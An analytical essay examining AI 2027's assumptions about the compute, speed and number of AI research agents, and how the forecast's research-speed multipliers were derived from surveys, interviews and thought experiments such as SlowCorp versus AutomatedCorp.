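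Recent estimates suggest that 10 million chips was a reasonable projection. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 the world's AI compute was equivalent to about 20 million H100s and OpenAI had 10% to 15% of it, or roughly 2 to 3 million chips. Dean had projected that the leading company would use an average of 1 million in 2025 and 4 million in 2026. At Dean's growth rate, 2 to 3 million would become about 7 to 10 million by the end of 2026.

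### Trading copies for speed

The same chips can run many slow copies of a model or a few fast ones. To generate a token, a chip has to read from memory the model's weights and a record of the text that the copy is working on. When a chip serves many copies at once, they share each reading of the weights, so each copy uses less chip time. But the chip has to read a separate record for each copy, so adding copies makes each one wait longer for its next token.

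Dean considers two extremes for a model with 10 trillion parameters, running on 1,000 specialised chips of a kind that a leading company might build by 2027. Filling the chips' memory with copies gives 440,000 copies at 45 tokens a second. Spreading each instance over ten chips and having it serve only ten copies at a time gives 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens a second. Making each copy 30 times as fast reduces the number of copies by a factor of 440 and total token output by a factor of about 15.

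The parallelisation exponent determines whether running fewer, faster copies provides more research labour. With an exponent of 0.5, the 1,000 fast copies provide about 1.4 times as much research labour as the 440,000 slow ones. With an exponent of 1, they provide a fifteenth as much. The definition rules out both extremes by requiring many copies and high speed together, which is harder than meeting either requirement alone.

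The AI 2027 supplements differ in how they divide compute between the number of copies and their speed. For early 2027, Dean projects 300,000 copies at 230 tokens a second, while Kokotajlo and Lifland project 200,000 at 400 for 2027 as a whole. Both work out to between 160 and 175 tokens a second per H100-equivalent, so they largely agree on the total. But 230 tokens a second, the speed projected for the quarter when the scenario's superhuman coder arrives, is only about 17 times human thinking speed. To finish tasks 30 times as fast as the top coder, an agent would have to take fewer steps or divide its work among several copies.

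### How much the requirement delays the milestone

In Lifland and Jurkovic's forecast, the median time to close the "cost and speed" gap is 6.9 months in Lifland's estimate, 6 in Jurkovic's and 13.5 in FutureSearch's. Lifland's figure is the second largest of his medians for the listed gaps and about a sixth of their sum.

The forecast's simpler model, which extrapolates the length of the tasks that AI can complete, allows a median of 4 months for cost and speed, with an 80% interval of 0.5 to 30 months. Lifland and Jurkovic reduced the figure because AI systems in METR's tests already worked about five times as fast as people and were perhaps five to ten times cheaper on average.

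Each forecaster started from how quickly AI gets cheaper, but they disagreed about how much cheaper it had to get. Lifland estimated that a 30-fold fall in cost would take between 0.35 and 1.5 years, then widened the range. The FutureSearch forecasters considered the same fall, which takes about 10.5 months if costs fall 50-fold a year. They also considered a 900-fold fall, to allow for 30 times the speed as well. That would take about three years at a slower rate of tenfold a year, which they thought too conservative.

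The December 2025 correction, which counts speed and copies separately, raised Lifland's estimate of the cost and speed gap to 0.7 years on the RE-Bench trend or 1.9 years on Epoch AI's price trend. At 1.9 years, it would be the largest gap on Lifland's list, ahead of the 1.5 years allowed for learning to do longer tasks.

The simpler model's figure of 4 months came from the uncorrected estimate and would also grow with the correction. An AI that does a task in a fifth of the time at a fifth of the cost costs as much per hour as a person. It still has to become six times faster and run in 30 times as many copies. Under the corrected method, this would take about half a year on the RE-Bench trend and 1.3 years on the price trend.

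The correction also assumes that 5% of the company's compute is initially just enough to run one agent per researcher at human speed. On Dean's figures, that share is worth about $3 million a year per researcher, so the assumption overstates the initial cost of an agent if one costs no more than a well-paid engineer. If agents started at $1 million a year, the company could already run three per researcher, which would shorten the two estimates to about 0.66 and 1.7 years. The rate at which costs fall affects the estimates much more.

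### How fast running costs are falling

The Epoch AI data that Lifland and Jurkovic cite cover the price per token of reaching a fixed score on various benchmarks. Prices fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, with a median of 50, or 200 for trends that began in 2024 or later. The correction allows nine months for a 30-fold fall, or about 93-fold a year, which lies between the two medians.

The cost of a task can fall by less than the price per token, or by more. Jurkovic gives the example of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model that roughly matched an older version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet about half a year later. Its tokens cost between a sixth and an eighth as much, but it used about twice as many, so the same work cost about a third as much. The tenfold saving in tokens on RE-Bench, by contrast, came from a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that cost the same per token as the old one, though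 Lifland warned that the jump between the two was unusually large.

More recent evidence suggests slower progress. Gundlach and colleagues (2025) used the prices of open-weight models to estimate how quickly the computation needed for a fixed score on graduate-level science questions has fallen. After removing the effect of better hardware, they found that it fell 3.22-fold a year, with a 90% interval from 1.54 to 6.75. Tadepalli, who uses this estimate, notes that it comes from a small set of models over a short period, from April 2024 to November 2025.

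The table applies the corrected method to each of these rates. In the middle column, all the savings go to making agents faster, as on RE-Bench. In the right-hand column, they go mostly to extra copies, in the same proportions as in the correction's Epoch AI calculation.

| Fall in cost per year | Years needed if savings become speed | Years needed if savings mostly become copies |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000-fold (RE-Bench) | **0.7** | 1.2 |
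| 93-fold (the correction's price trend) | 1.1 | **1.9** |
| 50-fold (Epoch AI's overall median) | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| 10-fold (the slower rate FutureSearch used) | 2.2 | 3.7 |
| 3.22-fold (Gundlach and colleagues) | 4.4 | 7.2 |

The figures in bold are the two published in the correction. In the slowest case, a company could wait more than four years between having an AI that matched its best coder at human cost and having a superhuman coder. However, that rate leaves out better hardware, and the company would also be buying more chips. If chips per researcher grew by half each year, the figures in the last row would fall to about 3.7 and 5.7 years.

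Progress may be faster than this for three reasons. Lifland argues that costs fall fastest soon after a task first becomes possible, because before then no amount of computation is enough. Gundlach and colleagues measured answers to exam questions, where taking fewer steps saves less than it would in a long coding project. The first AI to match the best coder might also already be cheap. Jurkovic expected it to cost 10 to 100 times too much, but thought developers might never let running costs rise far above human wages, in which case much of the gap would already be closed.

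The definition measures chips, and prices are only a proxy for them. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run models more than triples each year, while demand for tokens at current prices grows about tenfold. If demand outgrows supply, prices could stop falling even as each agent needs fewer chips. A company could still meet the 5% test during such a shortage, but it would lose more in sales for every chip it gave to its own agents.

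### A fixed share and a chosen one

A real company would not aim for 5%. It would give its AI workers more chips as long as the extra labour was worth more than the experiments, training or sales it gave up. Economic models of AI research can represent part of that decision.

In Tadepalli's model, AI research consists of many tasks, of which AI can do some share α. The developer has a fixed amount of compute for running AI workers and spreads it and the human staff across the tasks so as to get as much research done as possible. The tasks are complements, which means that a surplus of one is a poor substitute for a lack of another. Even with unlimited AI labour, research capacity can't exceed

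(1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ))

times what the staff could do alone, where σ measures how easily tasks substitute for one another. Tadepalli's central value for σ is 0.61.

If AI can do half of the tasks, the company's capacity cannot exceed 5.9 times that of its staff alone. The superhuman coder's workforce, with 900 researchers' worth of labour for every member of staff, already brings it to 5.8 times, so raising the AI workers' share of compute from 5% to 50% would add less than 2%. If AI can do 90% of the tasks, the same increase raises capacity from about 200 times the staff's own to 312 times, a gain of more than half. These figures leave out the losses from parallel work, which the model applies afterwards. They suggest that a small share is plausible for a system that can only code, but less plausible for one that does nearly the whole job. AI 2027 nonetheless uses the same deployment terms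 for the superhuman AI researcher as for the superhuman coder.

Tadepalli's model does not give a best share because it leaves out the compute used for experiments, and so most of what a company would lose by running more AI workers. It does show why the compute needed to run AI affects more than the date of the first milestone. For AI progress to keep accelerating with fixed compute and staff, AI has to take over new tasks quickly enough, and the compute it needs for tasks it can already do has to fall quickly enough. The second condition is the tighter constraint in 80% of Tadepalli's simulations. Uncertainty about how fast that compute requirement falls accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about whether the acceleration continues, more than all other inputs combined.

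*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) divides all of a developer's compute among customers, capabilities research and safety research, with assumed starting shares of 45%, 50% and 5%. The capabilities share covers both training and experiments, so the model can't show how a company would divide chips between experiments and the AI workers who design them. But it does show how much the meaning of a percentage depends on the date. Gan assumes that compute quadruples every year and that research speed rises with the square root of the compute devoted to it. A developer that started a year late could then match the original pace of research with one-eighth of its compute instead of half. By the same arithmetic, an AI workforce that needs 20% of a company's compute this year would need 5% next year even if the AI didn't improve, and would meet AI 2027's limit if the company's staff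 had not grown.

A regulator could also set the shares. Gan analyses a proposal from the AI Futures Project that would require developers to devote minimum shares of compute to customers and to published safety research, for example 70% and 25%. Those figures would leave 5% for all capabilities research. In Gan's model, cutting this share from 50% to 5% slows research to about a third of its former speed. If a developer spent the whole 5% on running AI workers, as AI 2027's definition allows, those workers would have no compute left for training or for their own experiments.

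## How the published multipliers were worked out

Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated the superhuman coder's multiplier of 5 by listing ways in which cheap, fast coding could get more research out of the same chips and guessing the size of each. For the superhuman AI researcher's 25, they relied mainly on informal surveys, the largest of 185 people and the smallest of five. They then scaled up from 25 to get the other two multipliers, 250 and 2,000. The speed and number of copies are explicit factors in the superhuman AI researcher calculation but affect the superhuman coder calculation only indirectly.

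### Five factors for the superhuman coder

For the SC, Kokotajlo and Lifland start by guessing that coding goes about 100 times as fast. In the earlier example of an experiment that takes 60 hours to set up and 120 to run, this would make one team's cycle about 1.5 times as fast. The company as a whole could gain even less, because other teams' experiments were already using the chips while this team wrote its code. A multiplier much above 1.5 therefore requires the company to learn more from each hour of computing. Kokotajlo and Lifland list four ways superhuman coders could help it do so, and one drawback.

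| Factor | What changes | Guessed effect on research speed |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible prioritisation | The company can lend most of its chips to its best project for a while | 1.5 to 3 |
| Smaller experiments | Teams look for cheaper versions of their experiments and do more work that needs little compute | 1.2 to 2 |
| Less waste | Agents check experiments for bugs, watch them run, stop them early and keep the chips busier | 1.2 to 2 |
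| Fancier experiments | Each experiment tests more variables or rules out more confounding factors | 1.1 to 1.5 |
| Lack of diversity | The agents are copies of each other and share blind spots | 0.8 to 1 |

Flexible prioritisation has the largest effect. Suppose the company's best team normally gets 20% of the chips. Giving it all of them would provide five times as much compute, but Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that the team would go only about 1.5 times as fast, because there would be little important to run on the chips while the team was coding. That speedup wouldn't justify stopping everyone else's work. With superhuman coders, the team could start each experiment soon after the last one finished and go about five times as fast. The company as a whole gains less, presumably because the other teams' projects still have to wait.

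A simulation that combined the ranges gave a total of 5.8, with a 90% interval from 3.4 to 10. Kokotajlo and Lifland refer to "four speedup estimates", but the total includes all five. The geometric midpoints of the ranges multiply to 5.8 when the loss of diversity is included and 6.5 when it is left out.

They settled on 5 after considering what the list might have missed. Superhuman coders could also build richer training environments, which would raise the figure, but time spent thinking and planning might limit research sooner than expected, which would lower it. A longer version of the same list also gave an implausibly high result for the SAR.

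The 30x speed and the 30x number of agents matter because they make coding time negligible and supply enough labour to check and watch every experiment, but none of the five ranges is calculated from them. If the definition had required only 10 times the top coder's speed, the cycle in the example would take 126 hours instead of 122, which seems too small a difference to change any of the guesses much.

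### A longer list for the superhuman AI researcher

The SAR chooses experiments as well as implementing them, so Kokotajlo and Lifland extended the list. They allowed a further factor of 1.5 to 3 for each of three improvements: more flexible prioritisation, better debugging and early stopping, and smaller experiments. They also allowed a factor of 1.1 to 1.5 for fancier experiments. For better research taste, they allowed a factor of 2 to 8 for the quantity of thought the agents could put into each decision and 1.5 to 5 for its quality, then multiplied the result by 0.3 to 1 to account for shared blind spots.

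Multiplying the seven new ranges together, and then by the superhuman coder's own speedup, gave an overall speedup of 417, with a 90% interval from 130 to 1,900. The midpoints of the seven ranges multiply to about 74, so by this method a company with superhuman AI researchers (SARs) would do research about 74 times as fast as one with superhuman coders. Under the published multipliers, it would be only five times as fast.

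Kokotajlo and Lifland set aside the estimate of 417 because it "feels too high" and because they considered their two survey-based methods, which gave 26 and 24, more reliable.

### Four steps from survey answers

The method that gave 26 starts with an imaginary company that has replaced each of its researchers and engineers with a digital copy that works 30 times as fast. It then adds the other features of the SAR one at a time.

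| Step | Factor | 90% interval | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone works 30 times as fast | 7 | None given | Two informal polls, adjusted by judgement |
| There are 30 times as many workers | 3 | 1.5 to 6 | Brainstorming |
| Everyone is as good as the best researcher | 2.5 | 1.25 to 5 | A survey of eight people |
| The workers are less diverse | About 0.5 | 0.25 to 0.95 | A guess |
| **Total** | **26** | **8 to 139** | |

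The first step gives 7 instead of 30 because the chips don't get faster. A researcher who does 30 days' work in a day has only a thirtieth as much compute for each of those 30 days. To estimate the effect, Kokotajlo and Lifland used informal polls of researchers about how their progress would change with ten times as much compute, or a tenth as much.

A Twitter poll included only the first question and got 185 replies. About a quarter of the respondents expected to go less than 20% faster with ten times the compute, and just over a third expected to go more than twice as fast. The median was between 1.2 and 2 times the speed, towards the upper end. Six AI safety researchers answered a second poll on Slack. Their median answers were 1.18 times the speed with ten times the compute and 0.6 times the speed with a tenth of the compute. The answers for a tenth of the compute ranged from 0.2 to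 1, and one person's separate figures for theoretical and empirical research counted as two answers.

Kokotajlo and Lifland then lowered the 0.6 to 0.4. They thought the safety researchers' work needed less compute than that of the people on Twitter, which might need less than work at a frontier company. The adjustment is reasonable, but it makes the most important number in the calculation a judgement. In their summary table, they attribute the 40% to "a survey", although neither poll produced that figure.

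They also had to get from a tenth of the compute to a thirtieth. Their formula assumes that every tenfold cut leaves 40% of the speed, so a cut by a factor of *s* leaves

0.4^(log₁₀ *s*).

For a factor of 30, this comes to 0.26, so researchers working 30 times as fast would make progress 7.7 times as fast. A footnote in the forecast gives the same formula but evaluates it as 0.22, which gives a multiplier of 6.6, rounded up to 7.

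The error is small and may be in the right direction. The Slack respondents expected a tenfold increase in compute to make them 18% faster and a tenfold cut to make them 40% slower, so compute seems to matter more to people who have less of it. If that pattern continued, people with a thirtieth of the compute would work more slowly than the formula predicts.

The two forecasters disagreed about whether to adjust further for working hours. AI workers don't sleep, so an agent that is 30 times as fast while working does perhaps 60 or 100 times as much in a calendar day. Lifland would have raised the 7 to about 10 to account for this, which would bring the total to 37. Kokotajlo kept it at 7, arguing that longer hours are less useful than faster thinking and that a poll about a tenfold change is weak evidence about a hundredfold one.

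No survey supports the second step. The factor of 3 is Kokotajlo and Lifland's estimate of what a company short of compute could do with 30 times as many workers.

For the third step, Kokotajlo and Lifland surveyed friends who were current or former researchers or engineers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They asked how many times faster research would go if everyone at the company were as good as its best person rather than its median person. Eight people answered between November 2024 and March 2025. Their median answer was 6.25, compared with the 4 that Kokotajlo and Lifland had expected. Since real staff have a mixture of abilities, they assumed that raising everyone to the level of the best would bring half of that gain on a ratio scale, which is √6.25, or 2.5.

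The last step accounts for shared blind spots and reverses most of the third step. Kokotajlo and Lifland "wildly guess" that the loss of diversity multiplies research speed by between 0.28 and 0.95. Their table gives the lower end as 0.25, but the geometric midpoint is about 0.5 either way. This guess halves the total from 52 to 26.

### Five interviews

The remaining method uses interviews published in Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025). In March 2024, interviewers spoke to five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. They asked the researchers to imagine a company with 30 AI copies of each employee, each with the same abilities as the original but working 30 times as fast. The compute for experiments and training keeps growing at its recent pace, and the copies have additional compute of their own. The interviewers then asked how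 long the company would take to make progress that would normally take 3, 10 or 30 years.

| Researcher | Speedup of one past project | Time for overall progress in the scenario | Implied speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5x | 3 years' progress in 2; 10 in 4 to 5; 30 in 10 | 1.5x; 2 to 2.5x; 3x |
| 2 | 2 to 10x | 5 years' progress in 1.5 | 3.3x |
| 3 | 8 to 11x, perhaps far more | 60 years' progress in 3 | 20x |
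| 4 | 10x | 3 years' progress in 0.3; 10 in 3 to 4 | 10x; 2.5 to 3.3x |
| 5 | No figure | 3 years' progress in 1; 10 in 1 to 2 | 3x; 5 to 10x |

Kokotajlo and Lifland summarised these answers as a speedup of about 5, with a 90% interval from 1.25 to 20. The geometric mean of each person's answer for the shortest period is 5.0, or 3.5 without the third researcher. The single figure does not show that the first and fifth researchers expected the speedup to grow over longer periods, while the fourth expected it to shrink.

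Kokotajlo and Lifland made two adjustments to turn the 5 into a multiplier for the SAR. They first doubled it to get the speedup in software alone, because the interviewees had estimated overall AI progress, about half of which comes from additional compute. They then multiplied by the same 2.5 as before, because the interviewees had imagined copies of every employee, whereas the SAR has to be as good as the best researcher. The result was 24, with a 90% interval from 5 to 112. The doubling is approximate. An overall speedup of 5 requires a software speedup of 9, since (9 + 1) / 2 = 5, which would make the result 22.5.

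Kokotajlo and Lifland were surprised that their two survey methods agreed so closely, and chose 25. But the methods are not independent, because both use the factor of 2.5 from the same eight friends. The imaginary company in the interviews copies each of its human staff, so it keeps their variety. Replacing those copies with copies of one excellent researcher would lose that variety, but the interview method makes no deduction for it. With the other method's factor of 0.5 for lost variety, the result would be about 12 instead of 24.

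Forethought warns that the interviewers found the five researchers through their own professional networks. It considers them most representative of researchers who expect fairly quick progress. All five emphasised how uncertain they were.

The interviews also provide evidence about lists of factors like the one that gave 417. The interviewers asked each researcher about the separate benefits of bug-free experiments, better experimental design, smaller experiments and better use of resources. Kokotajlo and Lifland calculated that multiplying these together gives an average of about 14, nearly three times the average of the direct answers. One likely reason is that the benefits overlap. If a bug check prevents a useless experiment, early stopping can't save the same compute again.

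The mismatch varies widely between researchers. The third researcher's factors multiply to 400 even with the lowest figure in every range, compared with a direct answer of 20. The fifth researcher's factors multiply to about 1.5, below the direct answers of 3 to 10. Most of the factors also apply only to the experimental part of a project, so their product isn't strictly an estimate of overall progress.

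This problem also affects the superhuman coder's multiplier of 5, which comes from the same kind of list. If that list overestimated by the ratio of 14 to 5, the true multiplier would be about 2. The estimate leaves out any help with choosing experiments, and including it would raise the figure. Even so, it seems inconsistent to discard the list for one milestone and keep it for the other with only a small reduction.

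### Deployment and skill in the figure of 26

Only the four-step method separates speed, number of copies and skill, so it can be used to estimate how much each contributes. Because the factors multiply, their shares have to be measured on a logarithmic scale. For example, if two factors of 5 gave a total of 25, each would account for half.

Speed and copies together give 7 × 3, or 21, and skill gives 2.5. Their shares of the 26 depend on where the loss of diversity is counted. If it counts against skill, skill's contribution falls to about 1.2, and speed and copies account for about 93% of the 26. If it counts against copying, the combined contribution of speed and copies falls to about 10.4, and they account for about 72%.

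The more natural figure is 72%, because the loss arises from running many copies of one model. The company could avoid some of the loss by using several models with different training, even if none of them was more skilled. Kokotajlo and Lifland introduce the loss as a correction to the skill step, however, which favours the higher figure. The interview method gives a split of almost exactly 72%, with a factor of 10 for speed and copies and 2.5 for skill.

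The imaginary company starts with digital workers who can already do everything its staff can do, and the calculation counts that ability as a factor of 1. The 2.5 for "skill" covers only the improvement from the staff's present mix of abilities to the level of the best. Without the starting ability, 30 times the speed would be useless, so assuming it affects how far the multipliers are true by definition.

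The factors listed for the superhuman coder can't be split in the same way, but the survey of eight friends allows a rough split. The friends also estimated the gain from better research taste alone, with a median of 3.25. Dividing 6.25 by 3.25 leaves about 1.9 for better engineering. If half of that gain, on a ratio scale, came from raising the present staff to the level of the best, that half would be a factor of 1.4. The deployment terms would then supply the remaining factor of 3.6, or about 80% of the SC's multiplier of 5 on the same scale. This estimate is crude because it divides one median by another and relies on only eight answers.

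### From 25 to 250 and 2,000

The superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) has the same speed and number of copies as the SAR, so the whole increase in its multiplier comes from skill. Kokotajlo and Lifland used the survey's figure of 3.25 for research taste. They left out engineering skill because they expected research at that stage to be limited mainly by the quality of decisions. The SIAR is two such gaps above the best researcher, and 3.25² is 10.6. They rounded this to 10 and multiplied it by the SAR's 25 to get 250.

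The calculation squares the survey answer, so small differences in that answer have large effects. Using 6.25, the figure for all skills, would give a multiplier of about 1,000. One commenter on *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, an essay that criticises the forecast, guesses that the best employee of an AI company uses compute ten times as well as the median one. That would make the SIAR 100 times as good as the best employee and give it a multiplier of 2,500. According to another comment on the essay, AI 2027's multipliers are too high, and the estimates of how long humans alone would need are somewhat too long.

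The calculation also assumes that research taste can improve well beyond the human range. Kokotajlo and Lifland argue that taste varies widely even among the best people, with no sign of a ceiling. They speculate that if there were a thousand or a million Earths, the best researcher on any of them would have about ten times better taste than the best one here, which matches their factor for the SIAR. They acknowledge that this is guesswork. In its December 2025 model, the AI Futures Project still uses the ratio between top and median researchers to help estimate whether AI progress would keep accelerating through better taste alone.

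For artificial superintelligence, Kokotajlo and Lifland measured the remaining distance in jumps the size of the one from SAR to SIAR. They allowed slightly less than one jump for outdoing the best people in the whole field rather than the company's own staff, and about half a jump for extending that level of ability to every cognitive task. The total of 1.25 jumps would increase the multiplier by a factor of 10^1.25, or about 18, to roughly 4,400. They reduced the factor to 8 because they expected further research to bring smaller returns. They describe this as "8x on SAR", which would give only 200, but the published 2,000 is eight times the SIAR's multiplier.

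The share due to the deployment terms therefore shrinks with each milestone. In the table, their contribution is assumed to stay at its SAR level, including for ASI, whose precise definition doesn't mention speed or copies.

| Milestone | Published multiplier | Deployment share if lost diversity counts against copying | Deployment share if it counts against skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAR | 25 | 72% | 93% |
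| SIAR | 250 | 42% | 55% |
| ASI | 2,000 | 31% | 40% |

The later multipliers are also less certain, because each one includes the errors in those before it. *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* argues that the forecast as a whole is a series of intuitive guesses, so the final result deserves much less confidence than any single step. The clearest case is the 2,000, which is the product of a figure based on small surveys, the square of a median from eight people, and a factor that Kokotajlo and Lifland cut by more than half by judgement.

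### Changing the factor of 30

Kokotajlo and Lifland's assumption about compute also shows what would happen if the definition required a different speed. If a tenth of the compute leaves 40% of the speed, workers who are *s* times as fast make progress

*s* × 0.4^(log₁₀ *s*) = *s*^0.6

times as fast. The speed step would be 4 for workers at 10 times human speed, 7.7 at 30 times and 16 at 100 times.

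The next table gives the resulting SAR multipliers, with the number of copies, the level of skill and the loss of diversity unchanged. The middle column uses Kokotajlo and Lifland's 40%. The other columns use the lowest and median answers from the Slack poll.

| Speed required by the definition | A tenth of the compute leaves 20% of the speed | It leaves 40% | It leaves 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10x | 7 | 15 | 22 |
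| 30x | 10 | 29 | 52 |
| 100x | 15 | 59 | 134 |

The entry for 30x and 40% is 29, the correct value of the formula, instead of the published 26. In the middle column, a tenfold increase in the required speed raises the multiplier fourfold. The choice of poll answer has a slightly larger effect at 30x, where it moves the result from 10 to 52. Evidence about how much experiments limit research would therefore help as much as agreement on the definition. The figures for 100x are the least reliable because they extrapolate from a question about a tenfold cut to a hundredfold one.

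The multiplier would change more if the definition also changed the number of copies. If the factor of 3 for 30 times as many workers followed a power law, requiring 10 agents per researcher, each at 10 times human speed, would give an SAR multiplier of about 10. Requiring 100 agents per researcher at 100 times human speed would give about 88. With one agent per researcher at human speed, only the gain in skill and the loss of diversity would affect the multiplier, which would be about 1.2.

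Any change in the SAR's multiplier would also change the later milestones' multipliers, because Kokotajlo and Lifland calculated them from it. With a required speed of 10x, the middle column implies multipliers of about 150 for the SIAR and 1,200 for ASI. With 100x, it implies about 590 and 4,700. The superhuman coder's multiplier of 5 would stay much the same, because none of its listed factors uses the number 30.

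### Two forecasters with one definition

Lifland and Jurkovic separately estimated the superhuman coder's multiplier under the same definition, and both gave wide ranges. Jurkovic estimated 5.5, with an 80% interval of 2 to 20, and Lifland estimated 8.5, with an 80% interval of 2.5 to 40. The original estimate of 5.8 has a much narrower interval, 3.4 to 10, but that interval covers only the uncertainty within the five guessed ranges, and Kokotajlo and Lifland say their real uncertainty is greater.

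These estimates also affected the predicted arrival date of the superhuman coder (SC). Lifland and Jurkovic's simulation assumes that AI already speeds up research a little and that this speedup rises towards the SC's multiplier as AI improves. They meant to interpolate the gain above 1, so that halfway between multipliers of 1.1 and 8.5 the speedup would be 1.87. A bug made it 3.06, which brought the median arrival date forward by about nine months. The AI Futures Project found that its December 2025 model gives lower speedups before the SC than the original simulation did, and that the bug explains half of the difference and the original interpolation method explains the other half.

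## Whether experiments limit a larger and faster workforce

If λ is 0.5, a company has 164 times as much research labour under AI 2027's deployment terms, but no more chips for experiments. The value of the extra labour depends on how far thinking, planning and checking can replace experiments.

### Three companies with the same computing

In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland (2025) ask how much worse AI research would go if people were slower, and use the answer to judge how much better it would go with fast AI workers. Their thought experiment compares three companies with the same total computing but different amounts of labour to direct it.

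| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to work on AI research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | All at the median of a leading AI company | The usual mixture, after rapid hiring | All at the level of the world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total computing | 10 million H100-years | 10 million H100-years | 10 million H100-years |

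SlowCorp's week represents a year of everyone working at a fiftieth of normal speed, and AutomatedCorp's 50 years represent a year at 50 times normal speed. SlowCorp has more chips and AutomatedCorp has fewer, so that total computing stays the same.

AutomatedCorp represents a company with superhuman AI researchers. Greenblatt and Lifland took its workforce more or less directly from AI 2027's projections for that milestone. The workers' 50x speed includes a factor of 3 for working around the clock. Greenblatt and Lifland also assume that running the workers takes a fifth of the company's compute, four times the share that AI 2027's definition allows.

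The argument has three premises:

1. SlowCorp would achieve much less than NormalCorp. Greenblatt and Lifland guess that NormalCorp would match SlowCorp's total progress in a tenth of its time or less.
2. AutomatedCorp has at least as large an advantage over NormalCorp as NormalCorp has over SlowCorp.
3. The amount of labour that companies have today is not special, so adding labour should help about as much as removing it would hurt.

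AutomatedCorp should therefore make progress at least about ten times as fast as NormalCorp, and Greenblatt and Lifland's best guess is 20 times. Conversely, someone who expects SlowCorp to do nearly as well as NormalCorp should expect little from automation. The argument is against believing both that slower staff would cripple a company and that faster staff would hardly help it.

The second premise allows for losses from parallel work. Staff numbers rise only fivefold from SlowCorp to NormalCorp but 50-fold from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp. Greenblatt and Lifland treat the two increases as roughly equal in value, which amounts to a parallelisation exponent of 0.7 for the smaller workforces and 0.3 for the larger ones. Each increase then multiplies labour by about 3. When speed is included, labour grows about 154-fold from SlowCorp to NormalCorp and 162-fold from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp.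 The second figure is almost the same as the 164 for AI 2027's deployment terms, so the thought experiment applies to them quite directly.

The third premise is the most doubtful, and Greenblatt and Lifland discuss several objections to it. A week may be too short for people to get a project started. A company may also depend heavily on a few very good people, and SlowCorp loses its best researchers while AutomatedCorp keeps them and improves everyone else.

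A more general objection is that companies already spend on staff and chips in roughly the proportions that suit them, so a large change in either direction could be wasteful. Greenblatt and Lifland compare this to growing wheat, where a hundredth of the usual water would ruin the crop but a hundred times as much would add little. They doubt that the objection matters much here. Research compute has grown by more than seven orders of magnitude since AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network, and both labour and compute have remained useful throughout. Companies also did not choose the present speed of research labour, since they can't hire much faster employees at any salary.

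Greenblatt and Lifland then imagine aliens who think 50 times more slowly than people but have as many chips. The aliens could make the same comparison, with a human company in place of AutomatedCorp, and the symmetry argument would give them roughly the right answer. Humans should expect a similar gain unless they have evidence that they are closer than the aliens to the point where extra labour stops helping.

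### Two replies about the slow company

A commenter on *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* argues that SlowCorp would fail for a reason that doesn't apply to AutomatedCorp. SlowCorp has 625,000 H100s for each researcher, and nobody today would know what to do with that many. An ordinary large training run takes longer than the week SlowCorp has. Research methods have adapted to the present ratio of labour to chips, which has changed enormously since 2012, but gradually.

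On this view, a fair comparison would use a SlowCorp that had always had many chips and little labour. Its engineers would have designed training runs to finish in a day and automated much more of the routine tuning. It would still be slower than a real company, but the commenter finds it hard to guess by how much. The reply weakens the first premise. If poor adaptation and the labour shortage contributed equal factors to SlowCorp's tenfold disadvantage, the labour shortage would account for a factor of only about 3.

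AutomatedCorp could be poorly adapted too, since its methods would come from a world with a different mix of labour and chips. But it would have plenty of labour to develop better methods.

Another commenter objects to giving SlowCorp all its computing in one week. Ten times as many chips do not make a training run ten times as fast, because the chips have to exchange data. The commenter would instead give the slow company AutomatedCorp's 200,000 chips for the same 50 years, and have its staff spread about 200 hours of work evenly over that time. This company could start a long run and come back when it finished. The commenter expects it to do much better than the original SlowCorp, though still much worse than AutomatedCorp.

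Greenblatt answers that readers should ignore any advantage or disadvantage from the length of a run, and could imagine that SlowCorp's chips are 50 times as fast instead of 50 times as numerous. The commenter replied that SlowCorp's networks, data collection and equipment deliveries would also have to be 50 times as fast, and that it was hard to ignore all of this. Greenblatt thinks these things matter little over a year of research. Even if he is right, they make the tenfold guess less reliable, because it depends on readers' intuitions about a company with so many unfamiliar features.

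### The equation for experiment throughput

The AI Futures Model of December 2025 replaces such intuitions with an equation. The AI Futures Project expects full automation of coding about three to five years later under this model than under its previous one, in significant part because it expects smaller speedups before that point. The model calculates experiment throughput, *X*, from the compute available for experiments, *C*, and serial coding labour, *S*, which is coding labour after the parallelisation exponent has reduced it:

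*X* = (α × (*C*^ζ)^ρ + (1 − α) × *S*^ρ)^(1/ρ).

All three quantities are multiples of their starting values. The exponent ζ, 0.65 by default, allows for diminishing returns to chips, so doubling them counts as an increase of about 57%. The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets the relative importance of compute and labour at the start. The parameter ρ determines how well compute and labour can replace each other. At ρ = 1 they are perfect substitutes, and at negative values they are complements. The AI Futures Project's median estimate is −0.155, which makes them weak complements.

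Because ρ is negative, the labour term shrinks towards zero as labour grows. With a fixed number of chips, the compute term stays the same, so throughput cannot exceed α^(1/ρ), however much labour the company has. The model then multiplies throughput by research taste, so a company that chose better experiments could make faster progress than this limit suggests.

The results depend heavily on α. The AI Futures Project's 90% interval for how much unlimited coding labour would multiply the pace of research is 2 to 201, which implies an α from about 0.90 to 0.44 if ρ is −0.155. Within that range, an α of 0.5 gives labour and compute equal weight, and an α of 0.58 reproduces the assumption in AI 2027's takeoff forecast that research with a tenth of the compute runs at 40% of the speed.

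| α | Speed left with a tenth of the experiment compute | Gain from 164 times the coding labour | Ceiling with unlimited coding labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.44 | 50% | 10.6x | 201x |
| 0.50 | 45% | 7.8x | 88x |
| 0.58 | 40% | 5.3x | 32x |
| 0.90 | 26% | 1.4x | 2x |

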